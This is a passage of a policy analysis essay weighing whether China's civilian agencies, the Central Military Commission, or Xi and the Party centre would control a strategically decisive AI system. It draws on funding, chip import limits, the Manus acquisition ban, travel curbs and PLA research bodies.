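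Johnson also writes that, in return, a 2025 government plan requires firms in major state projects to contribute their intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. If officials treated model weights as intellectual property, they could gain possession of them through public funding. That would extend the rule considerably, and it would affect only the companies that join such projects. Johnson gives no example of a developer handing over weights.

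The state also invests directly. The third phase of the national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. In January 2025 it provided most of the money for a separate National AI Industry Investment Fund of about 60 billion yuan, so the two sums overlap. The NDRC and the finance ministry launched a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund in December 2025. The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, and officials hope to attract about 1 trillion from other investors over 20 years. This fund backs young companies in many fields, so only part of its money will go to AI.

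Large companies spend far more than the AI fund. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the fund. The central government's 2025 budget for all science and technology was about 398 billion yuan. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards in 2026. The cards' total list price exceeds $35 billion, about four times the AI fund.

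These comparisons are rough, because companies can cancel orders and Alibaba's infrastructure also serves ordinary cloud customers. They also leave out state bank lending. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina collection that loans to small and medium technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some major banks want to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Counting those loans would raise the public share a good deal. But banks expect repayment with interest, and a loan doesn't normally entitle them to choose what the borrower's software does.

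The state is also giving up some control over the research it does pay for. According to Ben Murphy, also in the DigiChina collection, the five-year plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" in state-funded projects, including over technical methods, partners and spending. Planners want this because Chinese universities make many discoveries that businesses never use. The change may produce better technology, but it leaves a ministry with less control over a system it helped finance.

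### What civilian agencies have stopped companies from doing

Civilian influence over AI companies is easiest to see in the restrictions officials impose. The table lists the main ones, who imposed them, and under what power.

| Restriction | Body | Date | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning of Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip | CAC | 31 July 2025 | Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
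| Approval before accepting American capital | NDRC and other agencies | By April 2026 | Unpublished instructions |
| Cancellation of Meta's purchase of Manus | Security review office at the NDRC | 27 April 2026 | Foreign Investment Security Review Measures |
| Approval before leading AI staff travel abroad | Not publicly named | By May 2026 | Not reported |
| Limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip | Not publicly named | From July 2026 | Case-by-case import licences |
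| Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Commerce ministry and other State Council bodies | From 15 September 2026 | State Council Order No. 841 |

#### Chips

The United States used to be the main obstacle to Chinese purchases of advanced Nvidia chips. After Washington began allowing some H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese officials also limited purchases. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies to�apply if they wanted to buy a limited number. Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

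The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China without explaining why, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

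This is strong evidence that the Chinese government can restrict its own best developers and is willing to slow them down to reduce dependence on American technology. It is weaker evidence about which organ makes that decision. Reuters asked MIIT and the NDRC for comment, and neither replied. The government's control is also incomplete. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had entered China through intermediaries, and by October mainland sellers were asking about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. Officials can probably stop a company from openly building a very large cluster of foreign chips, but they probably can't stop it from getting a few hundred.

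#### Foreign capital and the Manus case

In April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told several private companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Regulators had also "decided on" similar limits for ByteDance, according to Reuters' corrected summary of the story, but Bloomberg had not reported that they had told the company. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and no agency has published the instructions, so it is hard to know how firmly officials apply them.

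The Manus case is much better documented. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In 2025 the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the business for about $2 billion.

The commerce ministry was examining Meta's acquisition of Manus by 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office for foreign investment security reviews had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the announcement was one line long and did not name Meta.

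The office is inside the NDRC, which leads the review system jointly with the commerce ministry. Under rules in force since 2021, a foreign investor must notify the office before taking control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including key technologies and important internet services. Control includes a minority stake that gives the investor material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says the decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI. He thinks officials disregarded the Singapore headquarters because the technology, many of the engineers and much of the data came from China.

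The NDRC, China's planning agency, appears to have forced Meta to give up Manus, a company based outside China. By August Meta was preparing to undo the purchase completely, and Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Some observers had doubted that the order would work, because Meta had already begun using the technology in its products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that one person familiar with the NDRC's thinking called the order mainly a warning about future deals and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump.

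#### Travel

By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies needed official approval to travel abroad. The authorities selected people for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not say which agencies run the system.

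State Council Order No. 841 took effect in the same month, but it is unlikely to be the legal basis for these restrictions. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other State Council bodies stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken rules, such as those on technology exports, and may endanger industrial or technological security as a result. A person's job or employer is not enough, according to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026). The travel approvals began months earlier and apply to people who haven't been accused of anything, so they probably rest on older security powers or informal pressure.

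The order still gives civilian agencies useful leverage. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* explains that exit bans on export-control grounds have no time limit under the order, and that the people banned may receive no warning. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely and change them easily. The threat of an exit ban may matter as much to a frontier developer as a chip shortage, because few people know how to build and repair its best model.

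### From supply to possession

These restrictions show that civilian agencies can keep a Chinese AI company out of foreign control, but none of them gives the agencies control of a model. When the NDRC cancelled the Manus deal, the company became independent again, and the NDRC did not acquire its software. Similarly, engineers who are refused permission to travel abroad still work for the same employer.

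Control over supplies also gives much less power over a model once it exists. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster for weeks or months, but running one copy takes little equipment. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of three servers with eight H200s each. At the prices sellers asked in October 2026, the three servers would cost about 18 million yuan, or $2.7 million. A company or army unit that already had the weights could afford them without help from the NDRC.

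Institutions with military connections can already buy computing from ordinary suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an conducts research related to military aircraft and missiles. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a local supplier, and it rented access to H200s and other powerful Nvidia processors through five contracts with Chinese companies that year, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The purchase was very small, and the chips were for the management school. The university also belongs to MIIT, so it is not really outside the civilian system.

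Defenders of the civilian view can answer that one copy of a model would rarely decide a contest. Winning one by speeding up research, or by attacking thousands of networks at once, might take many thousands of copies running together. Those copies would need large data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide and which civilian planners help to allocate. This is probably the best version of their argument, because it would apply even if the developer had paid for the whole model itself and never offered it to the public.

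Paying for and supplying frontier AI would not protect the civilian organs against their own superiors. If the Party leadership gave a military project priority, it could order the NDRC to reserve Ulanqab's machines for the PLA and the finance ministry to cover the cost. The NDRC would still allocate the computers, but the CMC could decide what they were used for. Civilian officials would have some bargaining power, since they know where the capacity is and which companies run it. But officials who used that knowledge to resist would risk their careers, so they could more easily delay such a transfer than prevent it.

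## The case for the Central Military Commission

The case for the CMC is that the Party leadership, once it understood what China's most powerful AI could do, would order the system handed to the CMC. A system able to settle a contest between states is an instrument of force, and the CMC commands China's armed forces. The armed forces also have more practice than ministries or companies in keeping secrets and protecting sites from attack.

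Several authors have defended parts of this argument, but nobody appears to have claimed in print that a Chinese company's decisive model would end up with the CMC. That inference is plausible given how Xi has dealt with other armed organisations, though there is no public evidence that the military has a laboratory able to train a frontier model.

### From instrument of force to military custody

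The belief that advanced AI would decide contests between states has its best-known defenders in the United States. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) calls them "sprinters" and includes Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among them. They expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to get it will have a lasting and probably permanent advantage. Webster, of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, does not plan on that assumption himself. He finds few sprinters in China apart from DeepSeek, partly because the Party sees such AI as a possible source of rival power.

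Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, two scholars at the PLA's National Defence University, have come close to the sprinters' view. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), they wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, would disrupt war far more than today's military AI.

Even so, an AI system could be decisive without resembling a weapon. If it could shut down an opponent's radars and command networks, the generals would have a strong claim to it, but so would the Ministry of State Security, which Western governments accuse of hacking foreign networks. If it instead gave China a decisive lead by doing twenty years of research in two, its daily users would be engineers, and it would contribute to military force only indirectly, as a steelworks does.

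The claim that force belongs to the CMC has stronger support. Under Xi, the commission, which already commanded the PLA, has gained control of other armed organisations. On 1 January 2018 the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that the State Council and the CMC had run jointly, came under the CMC alone. The coast guard followed in July. In the same reform, firefighting and gold-mining units moved from the paramilitary police to civilian bodies. The leadership seems to have sorted these organisations by whether their work involved armed force, and it might sort a decisive AI system the same way. But uniformed units with commanders and barracks are much easier to reassign than a company's software.

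The military's reputation for secrecy has some basis too. The J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight on 11 January 2011, while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was meeting President Hu Jintao in Beijing. When Gates brought it up, Hu, who was also chairman of the CMC, and the civilian leaders beside him seemed not to have heard about the flight, according to Kim's *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, a self-published study by a lawyer. Aviation enthusiasts had been posting photographs of the aircraft for about two weeks. A leader deciding where to put a decisive system has reason to doubt the value of secrecy that apparently kept the CMC's own chairman uninformed but did not keep the aircraft out of public view.

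Protection from attack may matter more than secrecy. Webster writes that if the sprinters are right, the United States should take active measures to slow China's development of AGI, and should expect Beijing to act aggressively as well. Chinese leaders who expected sabotage or missile strikes would want the computers in a protected place, and the PLA has decades of experience building underground command posts. But the PLA could guard the computers without owning them, for example by putting air defences around a company's data centre and leaving the company's engineers in charge.

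Xi chairs the CMC, so he would lose no formal authority by giving it the system, but he would risk slowing the system's development. If the model were still improving every month, further progress would depend on the people who had trained it, and they work for a company. The leadership could leave them at the company and give the CMC only the power to decide how the system is used. To possess and operate the system as well, the CMC would need its own engineers and computers.

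### The CMC's research and technical organs

The CMC already has several organs that work on AI or would use it. Most took their present form in reforms that began in late 2015, when Xi broke up the army's four powerful general departments and replaced them with 15 smaller ones directly under the commission. The right-hand column below is inferred from each organ's ordinary work, because no published plan assigns any of them a decisive system.

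| Organ | Main work | What it could do with a powerful AI system |
|---|---|---|
| CMC Science and Technology Commission | Guides defence research and promotes military uses of new technology | Choose and fund a project |
| Equipment Development Department | Oversees weapons development and procurement across the services | Contract for a system and bring it into service |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Studies doctrine and military technology | Test models and adapt them for officers |
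| National University of Defense Technology | Educates officers and engineers, and designs supercomputers | Build and run the machines |
| Information Support Force | Runs the PLA's information networks | Connect a model to headquarters and units |
| Cyberspace Force | Defends and attacks computer networks | Use a model for hacking or defence |
| Aerospace Force | Operates in space, including military satellites | Use a model to interpret satellite data |

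The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission is separate from the Party's similarly named Central Science and Technology Commission. Observers often compare the military body with DARPA, the American agency that funds risky defence research, but Kim warns against equating the two because primary sources on the commission's budget, staff and projects are scarce. A director of the military commission once said that AI might let China overtake more advanced militaries "on the curve", a racing metaphor for passing on a bend. The remark shows senior-level interest in AI, but the commission's job is to steer research, and it may have few laboratories of its own.

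The Equipment Development Department has more concrete power. It replaced the General Armament Department in 2016 and gave the CMC central control of weapons development and procurement for all the services. If the leadership decided to treat a frontier model as a weapon, this department would be the obvious one to write the contract, but it would be less suited to running the model afterwards.

The Academy of Military Sciences has an AI research centre that concentrates on deep learning and on how people and machines can work together. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha in southern China, studies robots and drone swarms, and comes closest to having the engineering base that a frontier project would need. Its Tianhe-2, the military's most famous computer, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, but the university built it for a national computing centre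 in Guangzhou that serves civilian scientists and companies. Tianhe-2 was designed for scientific simulation, which needs different chips from those that now train large language models.

#### The reorganisation of April 2024

The last three organs in the table date from 19 April 2024, when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. He had created that force at the end of 2015 to bring space, cyber and electronic warfare together. The Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force now do its work, and each answers directly to the CMC.

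This helps the military view in one respect, because if a decisive system worked by attacking networks, the CMC could assign it directly to the Cyberspace Force. The Information Support Force could carry the system's output to commanders across the PLA. But the change also shows that the military's technical organisation is unsettled. The Strategic Support Force lasted a little over eight years, and its successors are less than three years old. None of them is publicly known to have trained large models.

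#### The models that military researchers have described

The Chinese military's publicly known AI models are far below the frontier. In 2024 researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two universities outside the PLA described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They had adapted it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model family whose weights the American company Meta had published. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. Adapting a published model takes a small team and a modest number of chips, whereas training a frontier model from scratch takes a large company's resources.

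Published research shows a similar gap. In a survey covering work up to 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein found only one PLA institution among the top 20 publishers of AI articles in China's largest academic database. This evidence is limited, since military scientists can't publish everything they do and the number of articles is a poor measure of their quality. A secret frontier laboratory would presumably publish nothing, but its staff would still need to have trained somewhere, which in China usually means a civilian university or a technology company.

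### What the PLA says it wants

The PLA describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave it tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through networks. "Intelligentised" warfare, the stage it is now preparing for, uses AI to sort information, recommend decisions and control unmanned weapons. PLA writers generally picture a modern war as a contest between two systems of sensors, command posts and weapons. The side that processes information faster can strike many parts of the opposing system at once and paralyse it before the enemy adapts.

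A model that could disable an opponent's command networks would fit this doctrine closely, and officers trained in it would quickly see the model's value. But most of the applications in the doctrine are much smaller, such as helping a drone recognise a vehicle or helping a staff officer with a thousand intercepted messages. The PLA could meet these needs with many specialised models spread across its units, and could become thoroughly intelligentised without ever owning the country's best general-purpose model.

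#### The *PLA Daily* essay on AGI

Rong and Hu went well beyond these ordinary uses in an essay on page 7 of *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, on 21 January 2025. The essay was part of a long-running column on intelligentised warfare. Rong and Hu both belong to the National Defence University's College of Joint Operations. The university answers directly to the CMC and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer system for war games.

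The essay opens by rejecting the view that large models merely improve existing weapons. It acknowledges that people once expected too much of cyberweapons, but calls AGI "entirely different", mainly because it would speed up scientific and technological progress, which is one way a system might become strategically decisive.

Rong and Hu then consider how AGI would affect deterrence. If it gave the attacker a large advantage, the best defence would be to strike first, so each side would have more reason to fear the other. A state would also have to decide whether to let AGI fire weapons by itself. They think that refusing would greatly reduce the deterrent effect, while agreeing would let a machine make life-and-death decisions. They also doubt that people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves. The essay ends by telling readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and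 to give early priority to learning to work with it and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack.

The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", an ordinary commercial technology, and foreign analysts have sometimes confused the two. The essay spells the term out once and then uses the English letters "AGI". Its English translator takes this as a sign that the essay means the transformative kind.

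The essay is good evidence that scholars close to the high command have thought about AI that could decide wars, but it does not set out a plan for acquiring such AI or discuss which Chinese organisation should build AGI, pay for it or keep it. Editors at *PLA Daily* check articles against official positions, which makes an essay acceptable to the leadership but does not make it policy. The translator found no follow-up. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writing on AI turned to practical matters, such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models.

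#### Xi's instructions of July 2026

The most authoritative recent statement of what the PLA should want came at a Politburo study session on military modernisation on 30 July 2026. At these sessions a specialist gives a lecture, the members discuss it, and Xi delivers instructions. The lecturer was Sun Zheng from the CMC's strategic planning office, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

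Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, the shared network that links the PLA's units, which together should "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He told the armed forces to meet their goals for 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, and said that fighting ability was the final test of modernisation. Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported that a week later the defence ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, promised that the PLA would speed up the supply of advanced combat capabilities and build the intelligent system step by step.

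Neither Xinhua's account nor the spokesman mentioned AGI, large language models or a military laboratory to train them. The omission is only weak evidence, because Xinhua summarizes Xi's speeches and can leave out sensitive passages. Still, the PLA has been working on drones and networks for years, and a leader who thought he had to move fast would be unlikely to say "gradually".

Xinhua's Chinese report includes a passage, missing from the English version, that bears more directly on who would hold a system. Xi described an "integrated national strategic system", which joins civilian and military resources, as the only road to high-quality modernisation. He told central Party and government departments and local authorities to strongly support the armed forces. He also asked for military and civilian bodies to each perform their own duties while cooperating closely. People who expect the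 military to hold such a system could cite the order to support the armed forces, but the separate duties suggest that civilian bodies would keep running civilian technology and the PLA would draw on it.

Xi told the Politburo to deepen the fight against corruption and improve supervision of major military projects in the same speech in which he asked for an intelligent military. Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) quoted the line "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command." A frontier AI programme would be a major military project of this kind, very expensive and hard for outsiders to audit.

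### Military demand and civilian laboratories

Procurement records are the best evidence that the PLA wants AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals, which are notices inviting suppliers to offer a product, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrated on technology for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and found a broad range of demand. In some notices, the PLA sought systems to follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In many, it set short development times so that it could try a product cheaply and move on.

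The PLA also obtains AI through contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards to study how the PLA draws on civilian suppliers. Who won those contracts matters for whether the military could take over civilian AI, but the relevant point for the CMC's present position is that the PLA commissions much of its AI from others.

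CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published both studies, also reports that the PLA is seeking advanced chips designed in the United States and already uses language models trained on American processors. Together with the small models that PLA researchers have described, these purchases suggest that the PLA buys and adapts advanced AI but has little capacity to produce it. Open tenders cannot settle this, because an army with its own frontier laboratory might still buy such things for routine work, and the PLA would hardly advertise for suppliers to its most secret project.

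The publicly known state-backed AGI projects are also civilian. Matthew Johnson argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI is a top priority, but he places it within the Party's technology planning apparatus, not the armed forces. Rong and Hu's translator thinks Johnson overstates AGI's priority, because many of the documents he cites use the ambiguous Chinese term and probably mean general-purpose AI. If Johnson is right, his evidence supports the case for the civilian organs or the Party centre more than the case for the CMC.

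Johnson's best-known example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has told senior officials that his AGI project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's early nuclear and space programmes. But the institute was founded in 2020 with support from two civilian bodies, the city government and MOST. CSET found in a separate study that it has recruited about 30 leading scientists who trained in Britain and the United States. Unlike the Chinese companies that train frontier models, the institute has chosen not to build very large language models. It tries instead to get general intelligence from small amounts of data, drawing on research into the brain.

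### The Beijing Military City conjecture

All this evidence is public, and an important military programme would be secret. Webster notes that some serious analysts allow for that possibility. Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden administration, has suggested that China may be covertly committed to reaching AGI before the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University found little evidence of a state-led Chinese race for AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector.

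Webster has proposed that such a programme might be in a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the PLA was building it. The complex covers at least 1,500 acres (600 hectares), and guards forbid drones and photography, according to AsiaNews (2025). American officials believe it is a wartime command centre with bunkers to protect China's leaders in a nuclear war. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that a former American intelligence official expected it to replace the Cold War command centre in the nearby Western Hills.

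In his 2025 article, Webster mentioned in passing that China might be considering a giant AGI data centre at Beijing Military City. He expanded on the idea in a later post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argues that the command centre's official purpose would explain the guards and the digging, and that underground buildings would be hidden from satellites. Nearby Qinglong Lake could supply cooling water and partly disguise the heat. He adds that training works best on one large site because the processors must constantly exchange results, and distance slows this exchange.

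Webster acknowledges that little supports this conjecture. He says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He also points out that a government with a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. Finding nothing therefore hardly counts against the conjecture, which makes it difficult to test by looking at the site alone.

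One of his comparisons is also misleading. He says the complex is far bigger than Meta's planned data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which he puts at 92 acres. That figure (about 4 million square feet) is the planned floor space of Meta's buildings. Their site covers some 2,250 acres, more than the whole Beijing complex. Even so, the military site is large enough for a big data centre.

Electricity and heat offer a better test. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a commercial campus in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its computers draw about 221 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Epoch makes such estimates partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. A military site of the same size would give off as much heat and need similar power lines and substations. A lake and clever engineering could hide part of this,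 but probably not all of it, from American intelligence agencies that have been watching the site since construction began.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Ulanqab campus at $8.4 billion, about 3% of China's official defence budget for 2025. Chips would be harder to find. The campus appears to run on Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, and Chinese developers are already short of advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the PLA quietly took 100,000 processors or more, the companies that expected to receive them would notice, and they would notice even sooner if it also took their best engineers.

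The PLA could also hide a training project somewhere less conspicuous than a construction site already under foreign surveillance. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to the *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) by Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American think tank. A military project could rent space in an ordinary data centre under another name. It would not strictly need a single site either, since Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. This secrecy would depend on a company's cooperation, so the CMC would again be relying on civilians for the computers.

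The complex makes more sense as a place to use a decisive system than to train one. A command bunker already needs protected computers and secure communications, and it could easily house the few servers needed to run one copy of a model. If a company trained the system in Inner Mongolia and handed over the weights, officers near Beijing could run it without the cooling towers that Webster's conjecture requires.

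## The case that Xi and the Party centre would hold it themselves

The bunkers near Beijing and the data centres in Ulanqab belong to different chains of command, but both end with Xi. On this view, the choice between civilian and military organs matters less than it seems. Xi would put a decisive AI system under a small body that reported only to him, much as Party leaders set up a special commission for the nuclear weapons programme in 1962. He would call on ministries, companies and soldiers as needed.

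Xi and the Party centre would probably give the orders, but the case that they would also hold the weights and run the computers is less convincing, because a leader needs other people to do both and can't easily check what they tell him.

### Commissions headed by Xi and his aides

Three Party central commissions could supervise such a system. Xi chairs one, his chief of staff Cai Qi reportedly heads another, and his former chief of staff Ding Xuexiang heads the third.

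| Commission | Head | Office | A known decision | Link to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | MOST | Approved a national programme on the deep earth and mineral resources | Coordinates civilian and military research, but does not run weapons projects |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi, reportedly | CAC | Issued the national plan for digital development in 2021 | Early members reportedly included senior officers; no command over the PLA |
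| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Its own office, about which little is public | Called in May 2023 for better security governance of AI | Its field includes military security, but the CMC commands the troops |

Ding's commission has the broadest mandate over new technology. It replaced four older government groups, according to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, a report by Cheung (2025) for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. The commission chooses major national projects, deploys the national laboratories and coordinates civilian research with military research.

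The commission does much of this out of public view. The Party announced it in March 2023 but did not name its head. Ding's role became public in June 2024, when Xinhua reported a speech he gave to leading scientists, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. He still had the title in January 2026, according to China Daily's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Cheung found no official announcement of the first meeting, but a Beijing city agency later mentioned that the commission had met three times by early 2024. The science minister has said that it approved several major projects, but Cheung could identify only one. An AI project could be among the others. But a committee that meets about once every three months can only choose a project and appoint its leader, so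 someone else has to supervise the daily work.

The commission also has limited reach into the armed forces. Cheung expects military projects to go elsewhere, mainly to the CMC's own Science and Technology Commission and to a CMC body called the 995 Leading Small Group. The group shares its name with a weapons programme that China began after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Party leadership oversaw that programme directly, which is roughly the arrangement the Party-centre view predicts for AI, but even then it left the work to the PLA and the arms industry.

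Cai Qi's position is less certain. Sheehan says Cai chairs the cyberspace commission, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says only that he has positions in that commission and the national security commission. Either way, he is well placed to hear about a dangerous model early, because the Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to move quickly through him to the top leadership. As director of the Party's General Office, which handles the leaders' papers and meetings, he can also influence what Xi reads.

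The national security commission, which the Party created in 2013, would be the most natural choice if Xi saw a decisive system mainly as a danger. He chairs it himself, and it covers both domestic and foreign threats. Cheung notes that at the commission's May 2023 meeting, Xi told security officials to adopt "extreme thinking" but did not elaborate. He apparently meant that they should prepare for the worst. The official account of the meeting also mentioned the security of data and AI. But the commission publishes almost nothing about its staff, and there is no sign that they include people who can run large models.

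Chinese leaders also have a political reason to keep such a system under their own control. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile actors could use deepfakes and automated social media accounts to manipulate opinion and deepen social divisions, according to Mint's *China's Top Spy Chief Warns How AI Could Threaten Political Stability*. Chen was warning about enemies of the state, but a general secretary who took him seriously would also have to ask which of his own officials could use the best model against him. Chen's warning should be discounted somewhat, because a security ministry gains staff and influence when leaders are worried.

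### No Party commission for AI so far

Xi could put AI under a single body by creating a Party commission for it, as he has done for other fields. As of 1 December 2026, there was no public report that he had. Senior leaders were still dealing with AI through their existing posts. In October, Ding discussed AI development and governance with foreign business leaders and academics, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) identified him only as a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee.

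The nearest thing on record is a much more modest body, a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry. According to the Asia Society, it has its office at the NDRC and includes a separate organisation for AI, apparently managed by Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and vice chair of the NDRC. This looks like a coordinating office for chips, computers and industrial policy, and it sits inside a civilian agency.

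A secret AI commission is possible, since the Party kept the head of the science commission out of the news for 15 months. But it published the decision to create the science commission, because dozens of ministries and provinces had to work with it. A group set up to control one AI system would work with fewer bodies, so it could stay hidden more easily.

Xi may also prefer not to have one. The Asia Society describes China's AI bureaucracy as fragmented by design. Since the 2022 Party congress, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, with Cai handling information and security, Ding science and planning, and the vice premiers He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing finance and industry. Each can check the others. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics, calls Xi's approach "delegated centralisation" in the South China Morning Post's report. Xi keeps all his authority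 but leaves more policymaking to trusted aides, which saves him effort and lets him blame them for mistakes.

This style of rule supports the view in one way, because no aide controls enough of the field to claim a decisive system for himself. But while dividing AI among four rivals works for broad policy, where delay does little harm and the arguments can be useful, running one secret system would require Xi to give a single person or group much more power over AI than he has given anyone so far.

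### National strategic integration

A small body around Xi could do little unless it could draw on companies, ministries and the armed forces at the same time. Cheung describes a policy meant to make this possible, which he calls "national strategic integration" (officially, Integrated National Strategic Systems and Capabilities). Xi first discussed it publicly in March 2023, with military delegates to the legislature.

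The older policy of military-civil fusion, which has its own Party commission, is meant to share technology and infrastructure between the two sides. National strategic integration has a larger aim, which Cheung describes as pooling the most important resources of the central government, the provinces, state firms, private firms and the military to carry out national security tasks together. Xi's published priorities include sturdier defence supply chains, larger strategic reserves, better coordination between economic and military construction, and support for the PLA's goals for 2027. Cheung considers AI one of the most obvious candidates for integration, along with semiconductors and quantum technology. Xi was referring to the same policy in his July 2026 instructions to the Politburo.

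If the policy worked as intended, it would weaken both the civilian and the military cases. Xi could assign ByteDance's engineers, Ulanqab's computers and the Information Support Force's networks to the same project, and none of their usual superiors would own the result. Some officials' careers already span both sides. Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees industry, used to run Norinco, one of China's two main producers of army weapons. Cheung counts him as one of four members of the 2022 Politburo with backgrounds in defence technology.

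There is much less evidence of how the policy works in practice, and Cheung writes that very little is public about how it is organised. His own account still has two tracks, and he expects the science commission to oversee the civilian side while the CMC's bodies and the fusion commission handle the military side. The tracks would meet only at the level of Xi and his closest colleagues. The policy does not settle who should run a particular data centre, and a dispute over one between a ministry and a general would therefore have to go to them.

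A related policy, the "new whole-of-nation system", has produced actual organisations. It brings state agencies and companies together to work on technologies the leadership considers critical. In July 2026 Ding told China's leading scientists that the Party's leadership was the system's greatest political advantage, Xinhua reported. In the joint guidelines of October, the Party and government promised to use the system to speed up the development of "landmark products", according to The Standard.

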